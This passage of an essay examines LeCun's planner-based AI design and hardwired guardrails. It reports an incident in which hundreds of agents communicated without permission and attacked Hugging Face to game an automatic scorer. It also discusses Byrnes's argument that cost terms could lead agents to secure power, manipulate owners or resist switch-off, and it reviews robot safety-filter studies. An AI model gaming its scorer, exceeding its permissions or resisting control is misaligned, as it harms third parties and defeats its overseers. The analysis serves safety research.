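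METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and looked for ways to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Greenblatt (2026) adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

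The investigators relied heavily on other AI systems to read more than a thousand very long records, and METR warns that those systems were often unreliable. The agents' written reasoning also may not fully explain their behaviour. Still, the incident is strong evidence that an agent without an explicit planner can pursue a score in harmful ways. It doesn't show whether an agent with such a planner would have behaved better or worse.

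In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blames the people who ran the test. He says the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and he considers such incidents "totally preventable".

He is right that better isolation could have prevented the break-in. His claim about the agents is harder to accept, since they knew the attack was not part of their task, but it makes more sense if OpenAI had in effect asked for a passing score. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how the test was scored. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a report in Fortune, an agent that admitted failure got the same mark as one caught cheating. If both score 0 and undetected cheating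 scores 1, any chance of escaping detection gives cheating the higher expected score. Knox thinks this was probably part of why the agents behaved as they did. On that reading, the agents exploited a badly designed objective, and LeCun's planners could do the same if their designers made a similar mistake.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare an explicit planner with a learned policy while keeping everything else the same. Gao and colleagues used one scorer for both methods but had no world model. The Push-T benchmark compared planners with a policy trained to copy experts rather than to maximise the planners' objective.

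A fair test would use one world model and one objective with a deliberate flaw, such as a high score for one kind of breakage. One agent would search at run time. Another would use a policy trained inside the same world model to maximise the same objective, with the same total computing power. A third could copy human demonstrations, to show how much of the harm comes from optimising the objective at all.

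The researchers would then increase the search time and the policy's training in steps, recording the predicted score, the true result and the number of harmful outcomes. If explicit search is worse, the planner should cause more harm than the trained policy at the same predicted score. The test should include unfamiliar scenes, where a planner can discover a new exploit after release and a policy may repeat an old one. A small simulator would be enough at first, since the Push-T planners already exploit their world models in one.

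## Whether hardwired guardrail costs would hold

LeCun proposes to address most of the dangers described so far with a guardrail that the agent cannot alter. But even a guardrail that nobody can alter may fail if other costs outweigh it or if it measures the wrong thing.

### Penalties, constraints and filters

Suppose a robot should keep its arm at least 0.5 metres from people, and its task cost rises by one unit per second. Let $g(s)$ be the distance in metres that the arm intrudes into that zone in state $s$. One plan saves 50 seconds but brings the arm to 0.4 metres from someone's shoulder, a violation of $g(s) = 0.1$.

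With a weighted penalty, the planner minimises the task cost plus $w\,g(s)$. It rejects the plan only if the penalty is larger than the saving:

$$0.1\,w>50,\qquad\text{so}\quad w>500$$

A weight of 550 would block this plan but allow one that came equally close and saved 60 seconds. If the designer squares the violation, as in the distance cost described earlier, 0.1 becomes 0.01 and the weight has to exceed 5,000. To choose a safe weight, the designer has to know the largest saving any plan could offer.

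A hard constraint removes this trade-off. The planner may consider only plans for which

$$g(\hat s_t)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{at every step }t$$

where $\hat s_t$ is a predicted state and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the constraint admits the plan, and there is no weight to raise. A limit of 0.05 would exclude it. But the constraint tests only predictions. If the world model predicts a violation of 0.04 and the person then leans forward, the real violation could be 0.3.

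The third design is a filter, a separate program that checks each action just before the robot carries it out. If the action looks unsafe, the filter replaces it with a backup action such as braking. The filter ignores how much time a plan would save, and it works with a planner, a learned policy or a human operator. However, the backup must be safe in the circumstances. Stopping is usually safe for an empty robot arm, but not for one holding a pan over a hotplate.

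### Byrnes's criticism

Each of these designs needs a function that scores harm. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows how to write such a function so that an agent would care about people, and that some of LeCun's other suggestions would make matters worse.

Besides hunger and pain, LeCun's 2022 paper proposes a curiosity term, which would reward the agent for new experiences. Byrnes thinks all three would work against human control. An agent with a hunger term that predicts people might not recharge its battery would favor plans that secure its power supply, which might mean sweet-talking its owners or recharging without their permission. An agent with a pain term would gain from preventing people from hurting it, and one with a curiosity term would gain from no longer depending on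 people for things to explore.

Designers could delete these three terms, but an agent may need curiosity to learn at all. Useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also make power and resources valuable. Someone might also reply that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity and still make good colleagues if others treat them well. Byrnes answers that most people also have motives such as friendship and kindness, which good treatment doesn't create in a sociopath.

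#### A cost for kindness

LeCun's paper describes the social terms in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how engineers would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

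An agent could score very well on this measure by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. They would seem joyful and free of pain, and the agent would have plenty of company and praise. Byrnes says the design gives no strong reason to expect anything better, though he doesn't claim that an agent would certainly do this.

Two learned parts would have to work in unfamiliar situations. The frozen network has to rate scenes unlike the frames people labelled, and the critic has to estimate the future cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. The planner makes both tasks harder because any large search favours plans that its scorer overrates. For example, an agent might discover that films of happy people get good ratings from the frozen network, then edit its own films until some odd texture produces an extreme score. It might then resist anyone who tried to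 switch the film off. Errors in the critic would become more dangerous once an agent could invent new technology, because many of its possible plans would then be unlike anything in its records.

Designers could add a penalty for unfamiliar plans. Byrnes thinks the idea may be promising, but he expects the obvious versions to cripple the agent's ability to learn and do research.

Byrnes objects more to the content of the objective than to the architecture. He guesses that the human brain's equivalent of a suitable cost would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, but says nobody knows what those lines are. He also thinks that keeping the world model and the critic separate gives engineers more ways to intervene, because they know where each is stored, what it does and how training updates it, even if each consists of a trillion unreadable numbers.

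His criticism is more convincing for general terms such as empathy, where any labelled measure is likely to have a loophole, than for a limit on how hard a robot's arm can push, which engineers can measure without a learned judge.

#### The correction about latent states

A commenter on the post pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes latent states as input, while Byrnes had described a network that rates video. Byrnes accepted that using latent states might help the frozen network with unfamiliar scenes, but said that both problems would remain. It could also make labelling much harder. If someone feels physically well but is deeply distressed, the right label might depend on which of these the latent state represents, and the labeller can't see that. Byrnes also asked how a fixed cost could keep working when the latent states change as the agent learns.

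Roman Leventov, another participant in the discussion, suggested training separate networks to translate latent states into text. He also proposed slowing the world model's learning enough for the cost and people's understanding of the agent to keep up. He thought the most abstract levels of the model might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time. This would help a guardrail keep its meaning, but the agent would be slow to learn anything important about a changing world.

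#### Leventov's modification

Leventov makes a fuller proposal in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, where "H-JEPA" is the hierarchical version of LeCun's architecture. He would add a module called the Altruism Controller, which records how much the social terms and the self-serving terms usually contribute to the agent's plans. The normal balance depends on the level of planning. Efficiency should dominate when a robot opens a cupboard to look for a knife, but when it plans a whole day, the main consideration should be whether people will be happy at the end of it. If self-serving terms contributed more than usual to a day's plan, or the situation was entirely new, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or adjust the module that proposes plans.

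This might catch a plan whose main benefit was a secure power supply. It would be less useful against the heroin plan, which gets its high score from the social terms. The controller would rate that plan as unusually altruistic, so only the alarm for new situations could stop it.

Leventov would also add parts to the critic to judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and reasoning. He admits that people disagree about these subjects, that networks may not be able to learn them from examples, and that the agent could tamper with the controller. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinions counted, he would still have no idea what code to write.

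### Safety filters on real robots

The closest thing to a working guardrail is the latent safety filter, which uses a world model to check a robot's actions. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy built one for harms that are easy to recognise but hard to describe in equations, such as spilling a bag of sweets (*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, 2025).

They began by labelling recorded camera images as safe or failed, then trained a small network $\ell$ to give latent states of safe images a positive score and latent states of failures a negative one. This network can detect sweets on the table, but by then it is too late to prevent the spill. If the robot has just yanked up the closed end of an open bag, the sweets may still be inside but will fall out whatever the robot does next.

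To find such states, the researchers adapted a method from control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It gives each latent state $z$ a value $V(z)$ that satisfies

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible results. The value is roughly the worst score the robot would reach if it did its best to stay safe. Suppose the present image scores 0.8, but the three available actions lead to states with values of −0.6, −0.4 and −0.1. The best the robot can do is −0.1, so that is the value of the present state, and failure is already unavoidable.

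The latent states in the experiment with sweets had about 98,000 numbers, far too many to solve for $V$ exactly, so the researchers used reinforcement learning inside the world model to approximate $V$ and train a backup policy. When someone proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state and allows the action if that state's value is above a small margin. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. $V$ is a safety critic, so Byrnes's worry about critics in unfamiliar situations applies directly to it.

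#### What the filters prevented

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either red block over. The basic policy had learned with a penalty for knocking over the red blocks. Nakamura and colleagues then tested it with two kinds of filter, in 50 attempts each. The rival filter blocked actions whose estimated risk exceeded a set limit.

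| Method | Knocked over a red block | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training only | 36% | 0% |
| With risk-limit filter, looser limit | 28% | 4% |
| With risk-limit filter, stricter limit | 22% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 20% | 0% |

The policy often incurred the penalty to lift the block, as the weighted penalty example suggests. Better tuning might have helped, and the comparison used a learned policy instead of a planner. The latent filter was the least disruptive way to reduce the damage, but it still failed in 10 of the 50 attempts.

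A test on a real robot arm applied the filter to a policy that had learned a bad way to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The filter reduced spills from 11 of 15 attempts to four, and three of those four lost a single sweet. It didn't hinder a better policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with or without the filter.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but that the world model had never learned how they move. The filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the model's training data had to include failures. The researchers recorded 150 Skittles spills, but nobody could collect data on serious injuries this way.

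A filter of this kind also must be retrained for each new prohibition. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training one filter to accept any image from its training data as the thing to avoid, so a user can set the prohibition with a picture at run time.

#### Unfamiliar situations

World models can wrongly predict that an action is safe when the situation was missing from their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that was not in the training data. The world model predicted that the car would jump out of the area to a safe place, so a filter using that prediction would have allowed the manoeuvre.

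Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and to treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. If $u$ measures the disagreement and $\varepsilon$ is now the most that the filter tolerates, the safety score becomes

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\varepsilon-u)\big\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The score is negative if the state looks like a known failure or if the networks disagree too much.

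In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the new one. Unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. Using another measure of uncertainty reduced failures to 18% but left 28% of attempts unfinished. The new filter also prevented more collapses than the ordinary one when a real robot replayed 50 sequences of moves that had toppled a Jenga tower.

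Seo and colleagues offer no guarantee for the whole system. Networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction, and the method assumes the robot starts in a familiar, safe state with no visual distractions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares each prediction with what the robot then observes and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. This should help with gradual changes, but the filter can respond to an error only after it shows up in an observation.

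#### Hazards missing from the latent state

Sometimes a robot's sensors don't show the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, it failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

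In another test, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a low probability of spilling to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

Kim and colleagues found partial remedies. They trained a world model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones, and its filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera on the robot. But it often acted too early because it couldn't determine how hot the wax was. For the rice, they lowered the predicted risk at which the filter intervened. The system with touch and the camera-only system then each spilled from a full bottle in 14% of trials. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the system with touch allowed the movement 60% of the time, compared with 18% for the camera-only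 system.

An encoder can also discard a hazard that the camera shows clearly. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, used a JEPA design that LeCun helped develop. A planner steered a ball through a maze in which a block appeared at random places. The researchers compared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter that used the planner's latent states produced the same result for both scenes in every pair.

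They had set each filter to accept no more than about 2% of dangerous actions. To do this, they took one dangerous action from each of 598 recorded episodes, had the filter score how dangerous each looked, and used the eleventh-lowest score as the blocking threshold. If new dangers resemble the recorded ones, at most 2% should score below the threshold. All three filters came close to this target overall but differed greatly on dangers caused by the block.

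| What the filter reads | Block dangers accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent state | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Latent state of a world model also trained on safety labels | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Latent state of a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The first filter could meet the overall target because walls caused most of the dangers, and those can be detected from the ball's position. A filter can therefore do well on average but still fail often on one kind of harm. The filter with the separate encoder did much better. With it, the planner reached as many goals as it did unfiltered, and only 7% of attempts ended with the ball hitting a wall or the block, down from 48%. This counts against LeCun's plan to have every part of the cost read the same latent state, at least for important guardrails.

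The 2% figure comes from random actions in the recordings. Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended it to actions that a planner proposes, which are not a random sample. Their planner was also an easy test for the filter, because it minimised only the distance to the goal and ignored the filter's score. LeCun's guardrail costs would face a harder test, because his planner would search for plans that score well on them.

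### Where LeCun's replies are persuasive

LeCun expects engineers to fix failures like these in stages, as they did with aircraft. According to 21st Century Chronicle, he said that asking now how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one.

This is a good reply for harms that appear quickly, that engineers can reproduce and that people survive. The obvious repair for the Skittles filter is to record some spills from M&M's bags and retrain it. The same approach should work for household robots far more capable than today's. The reply is much less persuasive for harms that take years to appear or that nobody could recover from, and for an agent that, unlike a jet engine, can recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

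Byrnes also objects to learning how to build very capable planners before learning how to write the intrinsic cost. If researchers did this and published what they knew, anyone could build an agent that doesn't care about people before researchers knew how to build a kind one. He compares this to creating a new intelligent species and only later asking whether it will care about humans.

LeCun's second reply is that he would add many narrow guardrails to submission and empathy. This is persuasive for harms that an independent sensor can measure, such as excessive force or speed, and these guardrails may hold even if the planner is very capable. If a separate circuit cuts the power whenever a robot's arm pushes too hard, better planning won't help the robot push harder unless it can reach the circuit or get someone to change it.

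Narrow guardrails still miss harms that nobody listed, and if they are learned filters, adding more of them blocks more safe actions. The best filter in the maze refused 16% of safe actions. Five filters with that error rate would together refuse 58% if their mistakes were independent, and people would be tempted to switch some of them off.

His third reply is the comparison with law. According to CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous*, he would give advanced AI a "moral character" to govern it as laws and morality govern people. Laws can be useful without defining harm exactly, because they can require reasonable care and leave a judge to decide what that means in each case. A hardwired cost has no judge to interpret it, although a language model that checked plans might do part of a judge's job.

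Law also works largely after harm is done, through punishment and compensation, and depends on courts and police being stronger than almost any offender. The comparison with law is therefore most persuasive for agents of roughly human ability or less, and for harms that leave records and that a court can remedy, such as an unauthorised payment. Legal enforcement offers little protection against deaths, or against an agent that can out-plan the people enforcing the rules.
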